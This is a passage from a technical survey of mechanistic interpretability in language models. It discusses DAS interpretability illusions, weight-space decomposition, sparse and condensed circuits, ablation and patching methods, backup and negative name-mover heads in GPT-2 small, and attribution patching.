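Patching the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works as well as patching $h_3$. The mixture differs between the two runs because it includes $h_1$, and it can change the output because it includes $h_2$. The patch therefore sets $h_2$ to 2, a value it has on neither input, and activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway. The matching condition of Craver and colleagues is meant to exclude such experiments.

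Real MLPs have a lot of room for such mixtures. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' space have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal of the Mary-and-John task in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributes little. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

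| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, after a similar correction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the logit difference, although replacing the entire MLP slightly increases it. The evidence for the direction in the residual stream is much stronger. Makelov and colleagues also used their finding to explain why, as other researchers had found, small edits to a weight matrix can change a fact in a language model even when the matrix doesn't seem to store that fact. Such an edit can work by opening a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

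In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They say a distributed representation will often lie partly along directions that the next layer ignores, because nothing in training prevents it. A test that removes those directions and looks for a smaller effect can therefore reject a genuine representation. Their example is $h_3$ in the copying network. Removing the ignored part of that direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas the full patch changes it to 5.

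That example is less damaging than it looks, because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Scaling it back to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, changes the output to 5, and $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to make the result even worse. However, the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also passes with rescaling, and both directions fail without it, so the test can't distinguish them in this network.

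Their other objection is that in GPT-2 itself, patching the MLP direction made the wrong name win in only 4.2% of cases, compared with around 85% success in their own work with DAS. They conclude that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that a single component that shifts the logit difference by half won't often change the answer alone, but a few such components together would.

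I think the comparison with the whole MLP answers the question better, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the direction. On ordinary sentences, changing the name order changes the MLP's output in a way that barely affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues concede that the direction could still be real if the MLP contains two opposing signals that normally cancel and the patch disturbs just one of them. They think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction. Even if the two signals do exist, they would normally cancel, so the MLP as a whole would pass no position signal on to the name movers.

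### Pieces of the weights

Neurons, latents and directions all describe activations, which are the results of a computation. The weights carry the computation out, so some researchers divide up the weights instead. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the idea most simply. Each piece of a weight matrix has a direction $v_c$ that it reads and a direction $u_c$ that it writes, and the matrix's output is approximately

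$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

where $g_c$ says whether piece $c$ matters on this input. (In linear algebra, each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix.)

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for a good one:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
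- Anyone can remove the pieces an input doesn't need, in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

In the three-feature network from the previous section, the first matrix turns three features into two hidden values. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, gives at most two pieces here, so it can't give each feature its own. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, notes this limit on finding mechanisms in superposition. But we can split the matrix into three pieces, each of which maps one feature to its own direction in the hidden layer. If only feature 1 is active, the other two pieces output zero, so we can remove either or both without any effect.

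The third requirement is the most demanding. Suppose one piece raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would exclude them. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as parts under the third requirement. This requirement also rules out a kind of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, in which the decomposition has a separate piece for every training example and only that piece is switched on when the example comes up. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without explaining how the model works. It fails the third requirement because switching on a few of the other pieces as well would make the output wrong.

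Researchers have enforced these requirements in increasingly strict ways. The attribution-based method scores components that are each as large as the whole network, runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this newer method uses rank-one pieces and learns which are needed for each input, instead of always keeping a fixed number. It tests the pieces it treats as unneeded by removing random amounts of them. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

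Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms of toy models, even when those mechanisms are in superposition or don't line up with neurons, heads or layers. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these did anything, and a typical position in a text needed 205. When they gave the method between half and four times as many pieces, the number it used barely changed, whereas the transcoders had used nearly every latent available. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery* still cited this model as the scale the approach had reached. It proposed saving computation by decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* followed in September with a version meant to scale better.

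This approach changes what can count as a part of attention. In the 67-million-parameter model, head 1 of layer 1 looks like a previous token head because it attends mostly to the token just before the current one, but other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights that together produce this behaviour across the heads. When they removed the interaction between the two pieces, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended strongly to them. We can therefore list this pair of weight pieces as part of the circuit, instead of one head that clearly belongs and several whose membership is doubtful.

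Choosing the units doesn't settle how to treat standing conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". When they removed all but one of the circuit's output pieces in the last attention layer, the probability of the closing bracket fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece destroyed the prediction. They think this piece merely keeps activations at their usual size, much like the head that writes the same vector on every sentence. It still counts as a part under the requirements above, because the model can't make the prediction without it.

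The decomposition also fails its own strictest test. A brief search for harmful combinations of unneeded pieces did moderate damage, but a search sixteen times as long completely changed the model's output (a KL divergence of 40, up from 0.8). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an extensive search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough, and the size of a circuit depends heavily on how much is required. A graph of 14 pieces predicts the closing bracket if we remove every other piece completely, but it fails if an adversary chooses how much of each other piece to leave in. For a closely related prediction, a graph that had to withstand such choices contained 162 pieces.

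### Training networks to have smaller circuits

If good units are hard to find in a network, researchers can instead train one whose structure makes them easier to find. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

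Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that was equally good at predicting code. These were two separate networks, so the difference doesn't mean that an existing circuit shrank.

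The circuit for quotation marks has nine edges. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening quotation mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so even here most of their connections lie outside the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

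Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability, so sparse training won't produce a frontier model. Its value for this question depends on whether dense models work the same way. One result suggests they sometimes do. The sparse model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability, although two different mechanisms could share this weakness.

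Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and responds to it, but not that it handles that direction with only nine or so edges. They call these results preliminary.

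### Parts before and after condensation

We can compare more directly by starting from an existing model and changing it as little as possible. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this in rounds. Each round ranks the edges between heads and MLPs, cuts the lowest-ranked, and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the model's original outputs using the remaining edges. If accuracy on the task drops by more than five percentage points, or prediction of other text gets more than 5% worse, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

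Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models of up to four billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than the best circuits a standard search found in the original model in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The factor was about 18 for the Mary-and-John task but only 2.7 for completing Python documentation.

| Case | Circuit in the original model | Circuit after condensation |
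|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 61 heads | 24 heads |
| The 19 runs with the smallest results | 416 edges (median) | 13 edges or fewer |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 240 edges | 453 edges |
| Python documentation, Qwen3-0.6B | 798 edges | 1,877 edges |

(The last two rows are the two combinations where condensation did worse.)

The same procedure without any training gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. So training made the small circuits sufficient, and a longer search of this kind would not have found them in the original model.

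That leaves open whether each edge was already a part in the original model. Senthil Kumar found that the larger circuit from the original model typically contained every edge of the condensed one, whereas it contained only 8% of a random set of the same size. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because condensation begins by ranking edges in much the same way, so those that scored low were likely to be removed first. For the Mary-and-John task, we can also compare the condensed circuit with the one Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Of the 24 heads that remain, 17 are among the 26 in the 2022 circuit, including all three name movers, but three of the eight backups are gone. The other seven heads have no published role, and training could have given them one, as it did when Chhabra and colleagues turned a backup head into an ordinary name mover.

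The condensed model also chooses the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples. But the training only required the outputs to match, so the two models could compute them differently. The most informative test is to intervene on the same edges in both models. Senthil Kumar swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads send along the edges that condensation had kept. The swap flipped the answer as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed model and 64.5% in the original. GPT-2 small therefore already used these edges to choose between the names, but it relied on them less than the condensed model does, presumably because some of the signal also travelled along edges that condensation later cut.

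## Testing a component by intervening on it

Senthil Kumar's swap changed only one signal in the network. Other interventions delete a component's output, replace it with its average, or restore it in a run that lacks it. The same head can look essential in one of these experiments and irrelevant in another, usually because the experiments test different things.

| Intervention | What replaces the component's output | Question it answers |
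|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the behaviour depend on the component writing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a reference set | Does the behaviour depend on how this output differs from the usual one? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input | Does the behaviour depend on what differs between the two inputs? |
| Restoring patch | Its output on the original prompt, copied into a run on a contrasting prompt | Is this component enough to bring the behaviour back? |
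| Path patching | Its output on another input, but only as one chosen receiver gets it | Does the component matter through this route? |

All of these except path patching measure a total effect, because every later component reacts to the change before the model gives its answer.

### How much an ablation removes

Zeroing a component can remove far more than the information it carries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. Suppose a component's activation is 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other. The midpoint, 5, favours neither answer. If we set the activation to some value $v$, the dose is

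$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the other prompt's activation minus this one's. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. On the prompt with activation 6, zeroing gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5, which is five times as far past neutral as a full swap. On the prompt with activation 4, it gives +5, so the ablation makes the original signal five times stronger.

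Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose varies between prompt pairs. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two of GPT-2 small's name movers, 8% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for head 9.9, and 40% did for head 9.6. Resample ablation uses a value that the component takes on another input, but the result depends on which input is chosen. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found so much variation between replacements that they averaged over 15 other prompts.

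Zeroing a component that helps the right answer can even strengthen the model's preference for that answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation could change in response to the ablation. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the size is 10 and the stream favours the right answer by 5, of which the head supplies 0.5. The scaled preference is 5/10 = 0.5. Without the head, the stream favours the right answer by only 4.5, but if its size also drops to 8, the scaled preference rises to 4.5/8 ≈ 0.56.

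*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument for resampling that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could actually have. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, goes further and never sets a neuron directly. He changes the input step by step so that the chosen neurons fade, and the others respond as they normally would. This keeps the network in states it can reach, but the other neurons may change because the input did rather than because the chosen neurons affect them. In his small test networks, some of the links this method finds run from later neurons to earlier ones. Influence can't travel backwards through such a network, so these links are better evidence that neurons belong to the same pattern than that one affects another.

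### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what its output does to the logits with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes the reactions of later components. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects for each layer of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, using factual prompts such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect was larger on most prompts and in most layers, although we might expect the total effect to be larger because ablating a useful component should also harm whatever relies on it. Something later in the network was therefore counteracting the ablation.

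Suppose head A directly raises the correct answer's logit by 2, and head B reads A's output and lowers the logit by 1 in response. A then has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 1. Now suppose A has no direct effect on the logit, but B reads A's output and raises the logit by 1. A's total effect is again 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish these two cases, while ordinary patching can't.

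Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the Mary-and-John circuit. To test the route from one head to one receiver, a researcher:

1. Runs the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and saves the activations from both.
2. Replaces the head's output with the one from the other sentence, holds all other heads at their original values, and records what the receiver now gets as input.
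3. Runs the original sentence again with that input to the receiver, and lets everything after the receiver recompute.

When the logits were the receiver, the method identified the three name movers and two other heads. Replacing the name movers lowered the logit difference, while replacing the other two heads raised it. When the name movers' queries were the receiver, the method identified the four S-inhibition heads. A list of heads with large direct effects would miss these four because they work by changing where other heads attend.

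The two papers define "direct" slightly differently. Wang and colleagues include effects that pass through MLPs on the way to the receiver, while McGrath and colleagues map each layer's output directly to the logits. A head that affects the answer only through an MLP therefore has a direct effect by Wang and colleagues' measure but not by McGrath and colleagues'.

### Removing one input, restoring one input

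Ablation removes something from a run in which the behaviour occurs, while a restoring patch puts something back into a run in which it doesn't. The two tests can give opposite results, as two small circuits illustrate. Each circuit has inputs $a = b = 1$, and the baseline value of each input is 0.

| Circuit | Both inputs at 1 | Remove $a$ only | Both inputs at 0 | Restore $a$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
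| OR gate: $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate: $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either input is enough for the OR gate, so removing one costs nothing, while restoring one recovers everything. The AND gate needs both, so removing one costs everything and restoring one recovers nothing. Removing components one at a time therefore misses redundant parts, and restoring them one at a time misses parts that the network needs jointly. (Shapley values, which average over the orders in which we could add the inputs, give each input half the credit in both gates.)

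The section on superposition described an AND gate: the single neuron that detected a pair of features. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates wherever a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates wherever one head can stand in for another. A circuit can contain both, so a researcher who runs only one of the tests will probably miss some components.

Whether a pair of heads forms an AND or an OR gate also depends on which behaviour we study. If the behaviour is an OR gate's output of 0, both inputs must be 0 to produce it, so the pair forms an AND gate. This matters when the names are swapped, because patching from the sentence whose correct completion is "Mary" into the one whose correct completion is "John" restores the preference for "Mary" and removes the preference for "John".

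A successful restoration can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Removing components one at a time finds the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring them one at a time finds only the neuron, which brings back the whole behaviour by itself because its restored value already includes the head's effect. Restoration tends to find a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes.

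### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

The results of zero ablation and resampling can disagree just as completely. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons that mattered when set to zero, then replaced their values in several ways at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's.

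| Intervention | Drop in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | 0% |
| Use the 12 neurons' averages over other capital questions | 0% |
| Use their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The neurons would have passed most of the usual checks. They mattered far more than random neurons, their separate effects added up almost exactly, and the same subsets mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24%. But their values hardly changed from one question to another. A typical neuron had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from its average over the other questions by 0.12, so zeroing it moved it about twenty times as far from its usual value as an ordinary question did.

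Yavuz concludes that zeroing the neuron removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. This is an example, measured in a real model, of what earlier sections called a standing condition. The signal probably affects how strongly later components respond to the question, rather than just favouring one letter. The correct letter varied across the ten questions, yet the same neuron had the largest effect on all of them, even with the options swapped.

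The accounts of parthood disagree about these neurons, as they did about the head that always writes the same vector. The neurons are parts under structural inclusion, and presumably for Craver and colleagues, but not under the process reading. They can be parts under No De-Coupling only if an experimenter's changes inside the network are among the causes. Under causal contribution, whether they are parts depends on whether we replace their values with zeros or with values from other questions.

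"Constant" means constant across capital questions in one format. The same neurons might change a lot if the prompt had no lettered options, in which case they would carry information about the format. The experiment is good evidence that they don't help the model tell Paris from Stockholm, but it doesn't rule out that they respond to something else. It is also small and comes from a single-author preprint, with twenty questions, one model of 0.6 billion parameters and one random control group per question. The difference between 27% and 0% is too large and too consistent to be noise, but it doesn't show that such neurons are common.

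### Heads that compensate

Wang and colleagues found something like an OR gate by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model and found eight heads with large direct effects, the backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and two had mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong one.

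Ablating heads one at a time reveals little about which ones are backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A random backup outranked a random other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the paper instead removed the name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects grew, the figure was 94%. That higher figure partly reflects a shared method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. The 60% is more informative, because it shows how little a standard one-at-a-time search would have found.

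Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because switching off random parts of a network during training would encourage the network to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the model's top choice also lowered it less after the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that compensation restores only about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation can still detect an important component, though the component will look less important than it is.

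*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits this self-repair into three sources: the release of heads that had been suppressing the answer, the response of all the other surviving components, and the change in the final normalisation. When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which the other components supplied 0.51. When they ablated twenty or more, those components supplied at least twice as much as the release did. Some repair also occurred when they rounded the heads' weights to four bits instead of ablating them, so the repair isn't purely a by-product of ablation, although they made the rounding deliberately crude.

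The normalisation's contribution seems to depend on the intervention. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes part of the repair to it, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their models. They swapped values between prompts, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting a vector can.

### Is a backup head dormant?

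The word "backup" suggests a head that waits until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by weakening the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually. They used pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, moved the two heads' outputs towards their values on the other sentence, and measured how much each later head then contributed to the right answer. A head that switches on when the name movers fail should contribute the same amount until some threshold and more after it. A head that always responds to the name movers should follow a line:

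$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of head $r$, $\lambda$ is the dose as before, $\text{own}_r$ is the head's contribution when the two name movers favour neither name, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly $E_r$ depends on their signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the head contributes more towards the right name as the name movers weaken.

Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough in the network to respond. Seven of them followed a sloping line, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, which is more than twice the slopes of the other nine heads combined. Head 11.2, a backup, came next at −0.13. Because 10.7 is a negative name mover, most of the compensation in this experiment came from a head that had been suppressing the right answer and now suppressed it less. Two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, didn't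 measurably respond.

On this evidence, Ahmad and colleagues argue that the intact model already compensates, and that ablation only makes the compensation visible. The smooth response is evidence against a sharp switch at one common threshold. But they fitted their lines to averages over 300 sentence pairs, and heads that switch on at different points for different sentences could also produce a smooth average. They concede that their test can't distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves. They also left the third name mover, 10.0, in place, so the experiment was milder than the ablation that originally revealed the backups.

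If they are right, the case for counting a responsive backup as a part is stronger. The name movers' signal is presumably stronger on some sentences than on others, so a head that responds in proportion to it affects the answer on undamaged runs too. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 look more like spares that take over when the name movers are removed, at least in this experiment. They matter mainly to someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because that means dealing with every head that can take over the copying.

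### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the two heads' fixed matrices with the sign reversed, the heads copied the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge, since confident wrong answers are penalised heavily during training. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that head 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. This behaviour is called copy suppression, and it isn't specific to this task.

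A suppressor of this kind would also explain an odd result mentioned earlier. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on correct sentences, the negative name movers grew stronger along with the name movers. A head that opposes the current prediction in proportion to the prediction's strength would grow stronger as the name movers did.

One argument for leaving such heads out of the circuit is that a circuit is supposed to produce the behaviour, and the model prefers "Mary" more strongly without head 10.7. If the question is what makes the model favour "Mary" at all, the answer is the other heads, which outweigh 10.7's opposing effect.

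The case for including head 10.7 seems better. Unlike the 12 neurons in Qwen, it carries information about the names from the sentence to the output, and patching it changes the logit difference. If the behaviour is a logit difference of 3.56, then head 10.7 is one reason the difference isn't higher. If we left the head out, we would also misread the ablation of the name movers, because we would attribute to the backups compensation that partly comes from head 10.7 lowering the logit difference less.

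Leaving out the opposing heads also distorts the score. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and its opposing heads subtract 4, for a total of 4. A circuit with half the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones also scores 4, so it appears to explain everything. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. The KL divergence, though broad, would at least penalise such a circuit for departures in either direction.

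### Intervening on several components at once

Because no single removal can expose an OR gate, researchers have to remove components together. Yavuz measures how two components interact by comparing their joint effect with their separate ones:

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in the output when we remove the components in brackets. The OR gate gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 and the AND gate gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A value of 0 means that the two effects simply add up. For each group of 12 neurons in Qwen, Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets and found no pair with an interaction above the threshold. Removing those neurons together therefore revealed nothing that removing them separately hadn't. (A second study, on two-step questions, did find separate sets of neurons that could each change the same answer.)

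Ahmad and colleagues asked larger models whether statements were true or false. In some of these models, two neurons carried about half of the preference for the right verdict. The two neurons clearly interacted, because slightly weakening both changed the later components by more than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone. When only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

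A single intervention can give a misleading measurement of a later component, as it did for head 11.10. As the name movers weakened, this head's contribution first fell and then rose, unlike that of any other head. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal. When they changed 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. The first measurement had combined the response of 11.10 with that of 10.7.

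Testing every group of components soon becomes impossible as the groups get larger. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each would need its own runs. Bleher first tests links between pairs of neurons, then enlarges only the groups that pass. This requires far fewer tests, but it can miss an OR gate, where neither input shows a link when tested alone. He found larger joint groups in trained networks than in ones he built by hand for the same task. However, networks with random weights had groups of comparable size, so a joint effect is not evidence that the group developed during training to perform the task.

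### What an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, sort such claims into the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, they would look like this:

| Level | Claim about head 9.9 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The head writes more strongly towards a name when it attends to that name | Recordings from ordinary runs |
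| Intervention | Replacing its output lowers the logit difference, on average, for these sentences | Ablation or patching over a set of sentences |
| Counterfactual | In this sentence, the model would have preferred "John" if the head's output had been different | A result for the same sentence under the change |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next, but Joshi and colleagues think circuit researchers often treat it as if it does. An ablation shows that removing a set of components changes the behaviour on the tested prompts, and researchers then describe the set as the key mediator of the behaviour. Removing other sets might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for other prompts.

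They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims like the one in the table. A researcher can run the same sentence again with one output changed, and the network will compute everything else exactly as before, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened if a patient had not taken a drug. The harder step, which Hu and colleagues describe, is inferring "this head moves the name" from "changing this output changes the answer".

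Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The choice of quantity affects how to interpret the 5% drop after the name movers are ablated. This drop is a total effect, measured after the backups and the negative name movers have changed their outputs in response, so it can't be read as the name movers' own contribution. It shows only that GPT-2 small keeps about 95% of its preference for the right name when those three outputs are replaced by averages over sentences with unrelated names.

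## Scoring components with attribution methods

Patching a component takes a separate run of the network, so testing many components takes a lot of compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) estimate that exact scores require two runs per edge per prompt. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts, that is about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore usually rank components by attribution scores, which they can compute for the whole network from a few runs per prompt.

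Attribution methods measure different things. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component adds to the output. Gradient methods estimate how changing a component would change the output. Shapley values divide the credit for the output among components by considering every combination of them.

### A share of the logit difference

The final residual stream is a sum, so a single run is enough to find what each component adds to the answer directly. For the Mary-and-John sentence, direct logit attribution has three steps:

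1. Run the model and save the vector $\Delta_c$ that each component adds to the stream at the final word.
2. Divide each vector by $s$, the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream on this run.
3. Take the dot product with the direction that separates the two names.

$$\text{DLA}_c = \frac{1}{s}\,(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \Delta_c$$

The scores from direct logit attribution add up to the logit difference, apart from some fixed biases, which makes it the score closest to structural inclusion. Every component writes to the stream and so has a share, but we can't infer from the share what the model would do without the component. In the earlier example, head A raised the logit by 2 and head B lowered it by 1 in response. A's share is 2, but removing A would lower the logit by only 1, because B would no longer lower it.

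A small share can be just as misleading. The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so their direct shares are small even when the answer depends heavily on them. The head that writes the same vector on every sentence may have a share of 0.3 when "Mary" is the right answer and −0.3 when "John" is. These shares cancel over a balanced set of sentences, but on any one sentence the head seems to favour one name.

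### Estimating a patch from a gradient

A gradient gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to each entry of a component's output. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change that a patch would make:

$$\text{IE}_c \approx (a_c - a_c') \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\right|_{x}$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's output on the original prompt $x$, $a_c'$ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and $m$ is the logit difference. We run both prompts and save every component's output, then run one backward pass from the logit difference on the original prompt. This gives the slopes for all components at once, so the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass however many components there are.

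The quantity on the left is the indirect effect from the first section, so the score estimates causal contribution and depends on the choice of contrast as much as the indirect effect does. For example, a component with the same output on both prompts scores exactly zero, no matter how steep the slope is.

Edge attribution patching applies the idea to a connection from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, give the formula as

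$$\text{IE}_{u \to v} \approx (a_u - a_u') \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x}$$

where $a_u$ is the sender's output and $a_v$ is the receiver's input. We can combine the two because the sender's output enters the receiver's input by simple addition. The method needs no further runs, only one multiplication per edge.

By the chain rule, a component's score equals the sum of the scores of the edges that leave it. A head whose two outgoing edges score 2 and −2 therefore scores zero, though both edges may matter. This cancellation alone can make a ranking of components conflict with a ranking of edges.

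The choice of axes also matters. For example, the network that Makelov and colleagues used to illustrate dormant pathways computes $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. With 5 as the original input and 1 as the contrast, the hidden values differ by (4, 0, 4) and the slopes are (0, 2, 1), so the scores are 0, 0 and 4. This is correct, because the signal travels through $h_3$. If we instead describe the first two values by their equal mixture and the direction at right angles to it, the scores become 4, −4 and 4. The total is still 4, but two directions that carry none of the signal seem to be parts with opposite effects. Attribution scores for features in superposition have the same weakness, since they depend on whether we chose directions that the network uses.

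### When the slope changes on the way

Attribution patching relies on the slope at one point, so it can be inaccurate for large changes if the curve bends. Suppose a name mover divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its match score is 6 higher for "Mary". The softmax function, which turns match scores into attention weights, gives "Mary" 99.8% of the attention. A patch that changes the gap from 6 to −6 cuts this to 0.2%. But the slope at the original gap is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, while the true drop is 0.995.

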